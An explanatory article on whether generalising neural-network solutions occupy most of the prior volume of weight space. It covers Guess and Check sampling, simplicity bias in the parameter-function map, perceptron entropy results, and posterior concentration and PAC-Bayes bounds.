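# Architecture as a Bayesian prior: do the neural network solutions that generalise take up most of the volume?

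## What does it mean for good solutions to take up most of the volume?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, also called weights. Its architecture is the fixed part of its design: the number of layers, the number of units in each layer (the width), the connections between them and the simple operation each unit performs on its inputs. A weight setting is a choice of values for all the weights. Training usually starts from a random weight setting and improves it by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs miss the labels of the training examples. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each step from a small batch of those examples.

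A network's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the share of new examples from the same source that it gets wrong, and a network generalises well if its test error is low. A weight setting counts as a fitting network if it has zero training error or a training loss below a stated threshold.

Large networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so a great many weight settings fit the training data. Classical theory suggests that such a flexible model will predict poorly on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) demonstrated this flexibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by training standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million parameters,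 reached 100% training accuracy both times without any regularisation (extra penalties or data tricks meant to prevent overfitting). Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78%, about chance, after training on random ones. The architecture, size and optimiser were the same in both runs, so the range of functions the network can compute does not explain the 85.75%. Regularisation does not explain it either, since adding weight decay and random cropping raised the figure only to 89.05%.

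In the same experiments, a plain fully connected network with three hidden layers and about 1.74 million parameters also fitted the true labels perfectly, but its test accuracy was 52.39%. That was 33 points below the Inception network, which was similar in size and trained on the same data. The gap hints that architecture affects generalisation, but this comparison alone cannot show whether good weight settings are more common in the Inception design or whether the design merely steers gradient descent towards them.

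Some networks fit their training data perfectly and still fail on new data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network of ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) needs only 2n + d parameters to produce any labelling of n examples with d input dimensions. One such labelling gives the training examples correct labels and the test examples wrong ones, so a large enough network has a weight setting that gets every training example right and every test example wrong. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) deliberately produced such failures by using SGD to fit 11 training points with a "poisoned" loss that pushed the networks to fail on five test points. Ordinary training rarely finds such solutions, and that needs an explanation.

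### Guess and Check

One meaning is that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, fewer generalise badly than generalise well. Making "fewer" precise requires a measure on weight settings, usually a probability distribution fixed before any data arrive, called the prior over weights. It might draw every weight from a Gaussian, or uniformly from a bounded range. The likelihood of a weight setting is the probability it gives to the training labels. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1, which yields the posterior.

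In the simplest case the likelihood is 1 for a fitting network and 0 for everything else. Write P(w) for the prior probability of a weight setting w, and Z for the total prior probability of all fitting networks. Then

P(w | data) = P(w) / Z if w fits, and 0 if it does not.

The posterior is therefore the prior restricted to the weight settings that fit the training data, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Z is called the marginal likelihood, and it is the probability that the prior gives to the training labels.

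Networks with continuous outputs need a looser criterion for fitting the data, because an exact match with a real-valued label normally has probability zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, count a network as fitting if its output on every training example lies within τ of the label, where τ is a numerical precision, something like one in a million. A graded version makes the posterior proportional to the prior times exp(−loss), so no weight setting is ruled out entirely, but those with high loss are very improbable.

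Guess and Check is a learning procedure that draws weight settings from the prior until one fits the training data. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* includes a version with uniformly random weights among several gradient-free training methods.

The network that Guess and Check returns is an exact sample from the posterior. Let Z be the prior probability that a network fits the training data, and let A be any set of networks that fit, with prior probability a. The chance that the first k − 1 guesses fail and guess k lands in A is (1 − Z)^(k−1) · a. Summed over all k, this gives a / Z, which is the posterior probability of A.

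The procedure is a useful baseline because it follows no path through weight space and selects among fitting networks only according to the prior. If it generalises, the architecture and the prior are responsible. But it is far too slow to be practical, because the average number of guesses is 1/Z, and Z shrinks quickly as training examples and classes are added.

### Counting weight settings and counting functions

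Many weight settings can compute the same function. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, together with their connections, changes the weights and leaves every output as it was. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, therefore study the map from weight settings to functions. The prior over weights, passed through this map, gives a prior over functions:

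P(f) = the total prior probability of all weight settings that compute f.

The architecture and the prior over weights together determine P(f). "Function" usually means the network's list of answers on some finite set of inputs. A network that takes seven yes-or-no values has 128 possible inputs, so its function is a list of 128 answers. Madhow and Wang note that, with continuous weights, the set of large networks built to be exactly equivalent to a smaller one generally has probability zero, so a useful count must either include nearly equivalent networks or be restricted to finitely many inputs.

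With the 0-or-1 likelihood, a function f has posterior probability P(f)/Z if it agrees with all the training data, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a network has 1,000 possible weight settings, all equally likely. Forty of them fit the training data. Of these, 36 compute the right function, which is also correct on all new inputs, and the other four each compute a different wrong function. The marginal likelihood is 40/1,000, or 4%, so Guess and Check needs 25 guesses on average. The right function has a prior probability of 36/1,000, or 3.6%, and a posterior probability of 36/40, or 90%. If each wrong function errs on half of all new inputs, the expected test error of Guess and Check is 10% of 50%, or 5%.

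The same network looks much worse if we count functions instead of weight settings. Five functions fit the data but only one is right, so a learner that picked among the five at random would succeed 20% of the time. The gap between 20% and 90% illustrates the volume argument that it does not matter if most fitting functions are bad, as long as hardly any weight settings compute them.

### The volume hypothesis and its rival

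The volume hypothesis is that real networks resemble this toy case: among those that fit the data, the ones that generalise well have much more volume than the ones that don't. Volume means probability under the prior, and the posterior volume of a set of weight settings is its share of the volume left after excluding all settings that don't fit the data. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) define the hypothesis operationally, as the claim that networks still generalise when Guess and Check replaces gradient descent.

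What counts as "generalising well" depends on the task. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that volume is therefore a poor foundation for an explanation, because a training set alone does not determine which of the networks that fit it are good. They would start instead from simplicity bias, the tendency of the prior over functions to favour simple functions. The objection is partly right. If one of the four rare functions in the toy network had been the correct one, the correct function's posterior share would have been 2.5% instead of 90%, with the same architecture, prior and training data. But once we specify the architecture, the prior, the task and an acceptable test error, the posterior share of good networks is a definite number, so the claim that they take up most of the volume can be false.

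The rival explanation attributes generalisation to the training algorithm. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys research on this view, which holds that gradient-based training has an implicit bias towards some of the networks that fit the training data, and that these tend to generalise. The bias comes from the initial weights and how training updates them, rather than from an explicit term in the loss.

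Even in a model with two weights, gradient descent and Guess and Check can reach different solutions that fit the same data. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example has input (1, 1) and label 2. Every pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits, and these pairs form an infinite line. Gradient descent from (0, 0) stops at (1, 1), the point on the line nearest to zero, because every gradient of the loss is a multiple of the training input. Guess and Check draws both weights from a standard Gaussian prior and accepts any pair very close to the line. It ends near (1 + t, 1 − t), where t is random with a standard deviation of about 0.7. For the new input (1, −1), gradient descent always predicts 0, while Guess and Check predicts about 2t, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Gradient descent's bias toward small weights helps if the true answer is 0 but hurts if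 it is 3, since some of the random draws would then come closer. Zhang and colleagues make the general point that SGD on linear models converges to a solution with small weights.

The toy count can illustrate the rival explanation. If only four of the 40 fitting weight settings computed the right function and the other 36 computed wrong ones, Guess and Check would succeed one time in ten. If gradient descent on the same network still found the right function nine times in ten, volume could not explain its success.

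The two explanations can both be partly true. The claim that good networks hold 90% of the posterior is about weight space, and depends on the architecture, the prior and the data. The claim that gradient descent finds fitting networks with probability proportional to their volume is about training, and could be false even if the first is true. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, combine the two in a strong hypothesis that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks, though useful as a starting point. Experiments on the claim about weight space have so far conflicted, with evidence against it from random sampling and evidence for it from density estimates.

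### All of weight space, or one basin

Researchers use "volume" for two quantities that can differ. Total volume is the volume of all the solutions that generalise, wherever they are in weight space, and it is compared with the total volume of those that don't. Basin volume is the size of the connected low-loss region around one particular solution. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) formalises this, based on an older definition of a "flat" minimum, as the volume of the largest connected set around a minimum in which the loss stays less than a chosen tolerance ε above its value at the minimum.

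Suppose one bad basin has a volume of 10 units, and 1,000 good basins have a volume of 0.1 each. The bad basin is a hundred times larger than any good one, but the good basins have a total volume of 100 units, so Guess and Check would land in one of them about 91% of the time. It is just as possible for many small bad basins to have more total volume than one large good basin. Large numbers of basins are quite plausible, because just reordering ten hidden units can give 10!, or about 3.6 million, different weight settings with identical outputs, many of which may lie in separate regions.

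Published versions of the hypothesis differ in which volume they use. Pakman and colleagues define it by total volume among weight settings with zero training error, and note that some other recent work concerns basins. For example, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, compare the volumes of generalising minima with those of other minima. Scherlis and Belrose measure a still more local quantity, the region reachable from a trained network along straight lines without crossing a threshold. They also propose a basin version of the hypothesis, in which training favours each low-loss region in proportion to its prior probability but need not sample correctly inside it.

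Showing that good basins are larger than bad ones therefore supports the claim about total volume only if we also estimate how many basins of each kind there are. Sampling weights at random avoids this problem because each basin is sampled in proportion to its volume.

### Volume under which prior?

"Volume" cannot have its literal meaning, the higher-dimensional counterpart of length or area, when a network's weights can take any real value.

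ReLU networks have a symmetry that complicates comparisons of volume. If every weight entering a hidden layer is multiplied by a positive factor α, the layer's outputs are multiplied by α too, and dividing all the weights that leave the layer by α cancels the change. Dinh and colleagues use this to prove that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the low-loss region around every minimum has infinite volume, as long as neither layer of weights is entirely zero. They take a small box of nearly equivalent weight settings around the minimum. Rescaling by α moves the box without changing the functions in it, and multiplies its volume by α to the power n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If these numbers differ, a suitable α makes the box arbitrarily large. If they are equal, the box keeps its volume, but a sequence of rescalings produces infinitely many copies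 that do not overlap, all within one connected low-loss region. Since the volume is infinite for good and bad minima alike, it cannot show which take up more of the weight space.

Scherlis and Belrose ran into infinite volumes when they compared networks on images of handwritten digits. Several pixels were never used in these images, so the weights attached to those pixels could grow without limit without affecting the network's outputs on these images. They therefore replaced raw volume with probability under the Gaussian distribution from which the network's initial weights are drawn. The total probability is 1, so every region has a finite share.

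A bounded range also makes volumes finite, but the share held by good solutions still depends on how the functions are parameterised. Suppose a model has a single weight θ between 0 and 1, every value fits the data, and values above 0.5 generalise well. If θ is uniform, good solutions hold 50% of the volume. Now describe the same model by η = θ². The good solutions are those with η above 0.25, and if η is uniform they hold 75%. The functions are the same, but the share changed because we assumed that η was uniform. Carrying the original distribution over to η would have kept the share at 50%. Dinh and colleagues raise this general objection to flatness, arguing that the geometry around a minimum has no bearing on generalisation until the parameterisation is specified.

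"Most of the volume" always means "most of the probability under a prior over the weights", and the studies use different priors. Madhow and Wang draw weights uniformly between −M and M. Pakman and colleagues allow each weight only the values −1 and +1, so volume becomes a count over the 2^N settings of N weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried Gaussian and uniform priors of several variances on a small network with seven binary inputs. The choice had very little effect on the curve of function probabilities, ranked from most to least probable. This is somewhat reassuring, but similar curves can rank the functions differently, and a seven-input network is much smaller than an image classifier. The distribution used to initialise training is arguably the most natural prior, since gradient descent starts from it.

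### The Gaussian-process limit

For very wide networks, the prior over functions is approximately a Gaussian process. Consider one hidden layer of m units and a single output, f(x) = (1/√m) · Σ vⱼ φ(wⱼ · x), where φ is the operation each unit performs and all the weights are independent random draws with mean zero. For a fixed input x, the output is a scaled sum of m independent terms, so by the central limit theorem its distribution approaches a Gaussian as m grows. The outputs at several inputs become jointly Gaussian in the same way, which is what makes the random function a Gaussian process. Since its mean is zero, it is completely described by its kernel K(x, x′), the average of f(x) · f(x′) over random weights. If K(x, x′) is large and positive relative to the variances of the two outputs, random networks tend to give similar outputs for x and x′. Depth, the choice of φ and the pattern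 of connections all affect the prior through the kernel. The kernel also makes the marginal likelihood Z easier to estimate. In a two-class problem decided by the sign of the output, Z becomes the probability that a Gaussian vector, with one coordinate for each training example, has the same signs as the labels, and one can approximate this without billions of guesses. Valle Pérez and colleagues reported that this approximation reproduced the marginal likelihoods of finite-width networks remarkably well. However, results that rely on infinite width do not automatically carry over to the finite networks that people train.

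## Why do randomly chosen weights tend to compute simple functions?

The volume argument needs a very uneven prior over functions. If every function had an equal share of the volume, Guess and Check would pick uniformly at random among all the functions that fit the training data. Sampling experiments and a few theorems show that several kinds of network do have a very uneven prior, and that the functions with the largest shares are mostly simple. But this work uses "simple" in more than one sense, and the functions with the largest shares are often useless.

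### The parameter-function map

Valle Pérez and colleagues call the map from weight settings to functions the parameter-function map. They mainly tested a fully connected network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units each and one binary output, about 2,000 weights in total. At 32 bits per weight, there are roughly 2^64,000 weight settings. There are only 2^128 possible functions (about 3.4 × 10^38), because the network has 128 possible inputs and a binary output, so the map sends enormous numbers of weight settings to the same function.

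Besides reordering and rescaling, this redundancy also comes from ReLU units that output zero on every input, because the weights leaving them have no effect. Small changes to the weights also usually leave all 128 answers unchanged, because each answer depends only on whether the network's final output is above zero.

Redundancy makes an uneven prior possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the weight settings could in principle divide equally among the functions.

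### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues first checked that their network could express almost all of the 2^128 functions. They then drew up to 10^10 weight settings at random, recorded the 128 outputs each one produced, and counted how often each list of outputs occurred. Some functions appeared repeatedly, and the observed frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39, and ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice.

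Ranked from most to least frequent, the functions closely followed a form of Zipf's law:

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln N)

Here r is a function's rank and N is the total number of functions, 2^128, so ln N is about 89 and the formula has no free parameters. It gives the top function a probability of about 1.1% and the thousandth about 0.001%. If it holds down to the last function, the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples cover only about ten of those, so the rest is extrapolation.

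Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) partly checked that extrapolation in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They fitted a similar power law to a perceptron, a network with a single unit and no hidden layers, because the number of functions that a seven-input perceptron can compute is known. Their fit implied 7.63 billion functions, 91% of the true number. They could find every function for a perceptron with five inputs and no bias term, and the rarest ones departed from the power law. The estimate of 39 orders of magnitude is therefore rough, but even in the measured part of the range, the functions are very far from equally likely.

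To see what kinds of functions were common, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each one as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured how well the string compresses. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm reads a string from one end and cuts it into "words", reusing patterns that have already occurred, so a repetitive string produces fewer words than an irregular one. Their complexity score is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, multiplied by 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. The two constant strings, all zeros and all ones, get the minimum score of 7.

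In a sample of 10^8 networks, every high-probability function had a low complexity score. The plot leaves out functions that appeared only once, because a single appearance in 10^8 draws gives an estimated probability of 10^−8 even if the true value is far smaller. Probability also fell with complexity under other measures, including the size of the shortest logical formula that software found for the function and the share of inputs for which changing one bit can change the output.

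The same group tried a more realistic case, a four-layer convolutional network labelling 1,000 CIFAR10 images. These images allow 2^1,000 labellings, too many to count how often each one recurs, so the group drew 250 random weight settings and estimated the probability of each resulting labelling from the Gaussian-process approximation. More probable labellings again tended to be less complex. This supports the result of the small experiment, though less directly, because the probabilities come from a formula for infinitely wide networks.

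### A ceiling on the probability of complex functions

Dingle, Camargo and Louis had earlier derived a general limit on how probable a complex output can be when random inputs go into a simple map. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to neural networks, treating the weights as the map's input and the function as its output:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K̃(f) + b)

P(f) is the prior probability of the function f. K̃(f) approximates its Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints f's list of outputs. No algorithm can compute K(f) for every function, so in practice researchers use a score such as Lempel-Ziv complexity instead. The constants a and b depend on the map but are the same for every function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on P(f), and 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million.

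The reasoning behind the bound comes from data compression. Anyone who knows the map can work out the probability of each function and build a code in which common functions get short code words, of about −log₂ P(f) bits each. A description of the map followed by f's code word is then a complete description of f. The shortest description can't be longer than this one, so

K(f) ≤ −log₂ P(f) + K(map) + a constant.

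Rearranging gives the ceiling for the true Kolmogorov complexity. The bound is useful only if K(map) is small compared with the complexity of typical functions. This is true of neural networks, at least those with many inputs, because the length of a program that reads a list of weights, fills in the architecture and evaluates every input grows only logarithmically with the number of binary inputs n, while a typical function takes about 2^n bits to write down. The bound also assumes that the map is nonlinear, has many more inputs than outputs, and doesn't mainly produce pseudorandom outputs, which look complex to a compression algorithm even when a short program generates them. Valle Pérez and colleagues say this last condition is perhaps the least understood.

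The bound does not prove that any given network favours simple functions. It would hold even if all 2^128 functions were equally likely. Any function can be described by listing its 128 answers, so no function is much more complex than 128 bits, and the bound on its probability never drops far below 2^−128. As Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point out, the bound shows only that if a network's prior is biased, the bias is towards simplicity. They also discuss a real case in which all the permitted functions are about equally likely, a deep network with large weights and a different type of unit. The bound has been proved only for the true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large enough. Researchers have found empirically that computable scores also work on small systems.

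A random network can still compute a complex function under a strongly biased prior, because complex functions are far more numerous than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a function chosen uniformly nearly always has a complexity within a few bits of the maximum. If each function's probability falls as 2^−K, the two trends cancel and the total probability at each level of complexity is about the same, which gives simple functions a substantial chance of being drawn. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly this pattern in 10^8 random draws from a ten-layer network with seven binary inputs.

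### A case with a proof

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a bias exists for the perceptron. Their perceptron has n inputs, each 0 or 1, and one weight per input. It outputs 1 if the weighted sum w · x is above zero and 0 otherwise, and it has no bias term (a constant added to the sum). Let T be the number of the 2^n possible combinations of inputs for which it outputs 1. If flipping the sign of any weight leaves the prior over weights unchanged, as with a Gaussian centred on zero, then T takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 with probability 2^−n.

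The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. Let S be the sum of the positive weights. For any input x, let y be the input obtained by flipping every bit of x that has a positive weight. The sizes of the weights at the ones in y have total S − w · x, so the perceptron outputs 1 on x exactly when this total is below S. Each x gives a different y, so T is the number of possible totals below S. There are 2^n totals, one for each subset of the weights, and with probability 1 they are all different. S is one of these totals, and each pattern of signs makes it a different one. The 2^n sign patterns therefore produce each of the 2^n values of T once, so these values are equally likely.

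With three weights of sizes 1, 2 and 4, the possible totals are the whole numbers from 0 to 7, so T equals S. If the signs are minus, minus and plus, then S = 4 and the perceptron outputs 1 on exactly the four inputs whose third bit is 1. If all three signs are minus, then S = 0 and the output is always 0.

The table below covers all the cases for three inputs and compares them with a uniform choice among the 256 Boolean functions of three variables.

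| Inputs with output 1 (T) | Probability for a random perceptron | Functions the perceptron can compute | Average probability of each | Probability of T if all 256 functions are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/256 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/24 | 8/256 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 6 | 1/48 | 28/256 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 6 | 1/48 | 56/256 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 6 | 1/48 | 70/256 |
| 5 | 1/8 | 6 | 1/48 | 56/256 |
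| 6 | 1/8 | 3 | 1/24 | 28/256 |
| 7 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/8 | 8/256 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | – | 1/256 |

The all-zero function has a probability of 1/8, which is 32 times its probability under the uniform choice. The six functions with a balanced mix of answers have a combined probability of 1/8, so each is less likely than the all-zero function. The paper calls this a bias towards low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function's answers divide between 0 and 1.

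Lopsided functions are also simple in the sense that a short logical formula can express them by listing only the exceptions. For seven inputs, a function with T of 6 or less needs at most 41 "and" and "or" operations. A random perceptron computes such a function with probability 7/128, or about 5%, whereas a uniform choice among all functions picks one with probability about 10^−29.

Some functions are also more likely than others with the same T, by an amount that depends on the shape of the prior. Of the six three-input functions with T = 4, three copy one of the input bits. The other three take a majority vote of the bits after reversing one of them. If the weights are uniform between −1 and 1, each of the six has a probability of 1/48. With Gaussian weights, each copying function has a probability of about 1/37 and each voting function about 1/68. For five inputs, Mingard, Skalse and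 colleagues found that a copying function was about three times as likely as the average function with its T under uniform weights, and about ten times as likely under Gaussian ones. Their conjectured explanation is that each function occupies a wedge of weight space defined by a set of inequalities, and complex functions tend to need more complicated inequalities, which leave a narrower wedge.

The theorem depends on coding the inputs as 0 and 1. If they are coded as −1 and +1, every input has a negative, and a perceptron without a bias term always gives an input and its negative different answers. T is therefore always half the number of inputs, and the constant functions have probability zero. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues regard this as a special case produced by symmetry, since adding a bias term or more layers restores the preference for lopsided functions.

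### What bias terms and added layers do

A bias term lets the perceptron output 1 even when all its inputs are 0. If the term is tiny, it affects only the output for that all-zero input, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. With three inputs, the two constant functions then have a probability of 1/16 each, and each value of T from 1 to 7 still has a probability of 1/8. A very small bias term therefore slightly weakens the preference for the all-zero function. A large one outweighs the weighted sum, so the perceptron gives the same output for every input. As the spread of the bias term grows, the probability of each constant function approaches 1/2.

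Hidden ReLU layers have a similar effect. Purely linear layers leave the distribution of T unchanged, but Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that each added ReLU layer lowers the average entropy of the network's function or leaves it the same, in the infinite-width limit without bias terms. With bias terms, the result holds if their spread is large enough, and otherwise only after enough layers.

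The mechanism is a growing correlation between the network's responses to different inputs. If ρ is the correlation between two inputs at one layer, then without bias terms the correlation at the next is

ρ′ = (1/π) · [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) · ρ]

which is larger than ρ unless ρ is already 1. Two inputs that start with a correlation of 0 have correlations of about 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60 after one, two and three layers. The probability that a random network gives them the same label rises from 50% to 60%, 66% and 71%. With enough layers every pair of inputs becomes almost perfectly correlated, and the two constant functions take nearly all of the prior.

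However, adding layers doesn't always favour simpler functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared networks with seven binary inputs and found that complex functions were more common with two hidden layers than in a perceptron, most likely because a perceptron can't express most of them. With five and eight hidden layers, the distribution shifted back towards simpler functions.

### How much an input must change before the label does

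A function can also be simple in the sense that it is insensitive to small changes in its input. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) proved in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* that wide random ReLU networks have this property. They considered networks that give one of two labels to a string of n bits, and asked how many bits must change for the label to change.

Their first result is that, for large n, the average distance from any given string to the nearest string with a different label is at least √(n / (2π ln n)) bits. The second is that the average number of flips needed to change the label, when bits are flipped in a random order, grows in proportion to n. A rough calculation gave at least n/4, and simulations of networks with two hidden layers gave about n/3. For a function chosen uniformly at random, the average distance is 1 and the average number of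 flips is 2, however long the string is.

For a 784-bit input, the size of a black-and-white image of a handwritten digit, the formulas put the number of bit flips needed to change the label at about 4.3 if one picks the most damaging flips and about 260 if one flips bits at random. The random network is therefore far more stable than a uniformly chosen function, but a few well-chosen flips can still change its label.

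The n/4 figure comes from adding up the effects of single bit flips. Flipping one bit changes the network's output by a random amount with a standard deviation of at most about 2/√n times the output's typical size. If successive changes are independent, h flips change the output by about 2√(h/n) times its typical size, which is large enough to reverse the sign once h is around n/4. Choosing the best bit at every step reverses the sign in far fewer flips, which is why the first result has a square root.

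The proofs use the Gaussian-process approximation, so they apply strictly only to very wide networks. In simulations of 1,000 random networks at each size, the predicted distance to the nearest differently labelled string held for strings of about 100 bits or more, with a constant of 0.405 compared with the theoretical 0.399. De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. After training, the average distance from a random string to a change of label was still close to 4.3 bits, while the distance for real images was much larger. In another 20 trained networks, the average distance was 10.47 bits for test images that the networks labelled correctly and 2.30 bits for those they got wrong.

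### Simple in which sense?

These results concern overlapping but distinct properties: compressibility, short logical formulas, lopsided answers and insensitivity to small changes. Wide ReLU networks with random weights don't favour every function that has a short description. For example, a very short program can compute the parity function, which outputs 1 if the number of ones in the input is odd. But flipping any single bit changes the answer, and De Palma and colleagues conclude that the probability of a random wide network computing parity is exponentially small in n.

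The Lempel-Ziv score rates the digits of π as complex, even though a short program can print them. It also gives low scores to lopsided functions, so part of the measured link between probability and compressibility may be a preference for lopsided functions. The differences among functions with the same T show that this isn't the whole explanation, at least for the perceptron.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Even if Kolmogorov complexity were an objective measure of simplicity, any actual predictor has to correspond to a computable measure of description length, and there are many such measures. The objection has some force, because any prior favours "simple" functions if we define a function's complexity as −log₂ P(f). The claim of a simplicity bias is informative only if the measure of complexity is defined independently of the network. Lempel-Ziv compression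 and formula length meet this condition, but neither has been shown to capture the kind of regularity found in photographs or language. Valle Pérez and colleagues call it an open question which measure best describes real-world regularity.

The direct counts are also limited to networks with seven binary inputs. Nobody can repeat them for an image classifier, because it can compute so many functions that no feasible sample would include the same one twice. The evidence for larger networks comes from infinite-width approximations or from coarser statistics. For example, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues drew 10^5 random convolutional networks, applied each to 100 images from MNIST or CIFAR10, and again found a preference for lopsided labellings. Pakman and colleagues cite later work by Teney and colleagues, who found that most of the weight space of an untrained network corresponds to functions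 of a characteristic complexity, which is often but not always low.

The most serious weakness is that many of the favoured functions are trivial. A network that labels every digit odd is as simple as a classifier can be but is wrong about half of the time. In very deep ReLU networks, the two constant functions have almost all of the prior probability, so a strong bias towards simplicity is not by itself evidence that the solutions that generalise have a large volume. But a training set that contains both labels excludes both constants. The prior can then help only through the relative probabilities of the remaining functions, which the sampling experiments show can also differ by many orders of magnitude.

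## Why would good solutions dominate once the network fits the data?

Each training example rules out some networks, and on average it rules out a larger share of those that generalise badly than of those that generalise well. This difference compounds over many examples, so solutions that generalise can start with a tiny share of the prior and end up with almost all of the posterior.

### Surviving m examples

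In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) studied this effect in layered networks with binary weights, using a Boolean problem simple enough to solve numerically. They found that the learning curve, which plots average accuracy against the number of training examples, depends only on how accuracy varies across the networks before training.

Networks that generalise poorly are much less likely to fit all the training data than networks that generalise well. Let g be the probability that a particular network labels a random example correctly. If the m training examples are independent draws from the same source, the network labels all of them correctly with probability g^m. For 100 examples, this probability is about 37% when g = 0.99 and about 1 in 38,000 when g = 0.9.

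Now let ρ(g) be the share of the prior volume with accuracy g. After m examples, the average volume left at that accuracy is ρ(g) · g^m, and the average total fitting volume is

Z(m) = Σ ρ(g) · g^m

where the sum runs over all values of g. Weighting each accuracy by the volume left at it gives the expected accuracy of a random fitting network:

G(m) = Σ ρ(g) · g^(m+1) / Σ ρ(g) · g^m = Z(m+1) / Z(m)

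The expected accuracy is therefore the fraction of the fitting volume that survives one more example.

Suppose one part in a million of the prior volume has g = 0.99 and the rest has g = 0.5, which is chance level for two classes.

| Training examples | Fitting volume, g = 0.99 | Fitting volume, g = 0.5 | Good share of the posterior | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 × 10^−6 | 1.00 | 0.0001% | 50.0% |
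| 10 | 0.90 × 10^−6 | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 0.09% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 0.82 × 10^−6 | 0.95 × 10^−6 | 46% | 72.6% |
| 21 | 0.81 × 10^−6 | 0.48 × 10^−6 | 63% | 80.8% |
| 30 | 0.74 × 10^−6 | 9.3 × 10^−10 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 40 | 0.67 × 10^−6 | 9.1 × 10^−13 | 99.9999% | 99.0% |

Each example nearly doubles the ratio of good to bad volume, multiplying it by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The good volume exceeds the bad from the 21st example and is about 735,000 times as large by the 40th. Both volumes shrink with each example, the good by 1% and the bad by half, so the total volume that fits the data shrinks by about half per example at first and by about 1% once the good networks dominate.

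The number of examples needed for the crossover depends on the logarithm of the good part's initial share. If that share were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the crossover would come at 41 examples instead of 21. The share can be far smaller in large networks. If it were e^−100,000 in a network with millions of weights, the crossover would take about 146,000 examples. The crossover also comes later when the other networks have a higher g. With the original share of one in a million, it takes 145 examples if their g is 0.9, and about 1,360 if their g is 0.98.

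The calculation also shows why an uneven prior matters. If a network with seven binary inputs gave all 2^128 functions equal probability, the correct function would have probability 2^−128. Functions that agree with it only by chance lose half their volume with each example, so the correct function would need 128 examples to outweigh them. The training set would then contain every possible input, leaving none to predict.

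### The averaging assumption

The volumes in the table are averages over all training sets of a given size. The posterior for a particular training set is a ratio of two volumes, and dividing the averages gives the right answer only if the volumes vary little from one training set to another. That condition is plausible if different networks make their mistakes on different inputs, but it fails if they share mistakes.

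If all the good networks in the example are wrong on the same 1% of inputs, a training set of 40 examples has a 33% chance of including one of those inputs and eliminating every good network. If all the bad networks are instead wrong on the same half of the inputs, ten examples have a 99.9% chance of eliminating every bad network, although the table gives the good networks only 0.09% of the posterior after ten examples.

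### A bound without averaging

PAC-Bayes theorems (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") avoid the averaging assumption. They apply to a learner that picks a function at random from a distribution Q, and they bound its error according to how far Q is from a prior P fixed before the data arrived. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this distance as the average of ln(Q/P) over draws from Q. If Q is the posterior for exact fitting, every fitting function has Q/P = 1/Z, so the divergence is ln(1/Z).

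Valle Pérez and colleagues used a version of the theorem for learners with zero training error:

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/Z) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here ε is the expected error of one draw from the posterior, m is the number of training examples and Z is the marginal likelihood. The inequality holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. When ε is small, the left side is approximately ε, so the error is at most roughly ln(1/Z)/m. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

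With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the term ln(2m/δ) is only about 13. If ln(1/Z) is 1,000, the expected error is at most 9.6%. If the labels are 10,000 fair coin flips under the prior, ln(1/Z) is 6,931 and the bound is just over 50%, no better than guessing. The bound is loose for small training sets. In the example above, the bound at 40 training examples is 42.5%, but the true error is about 1%.

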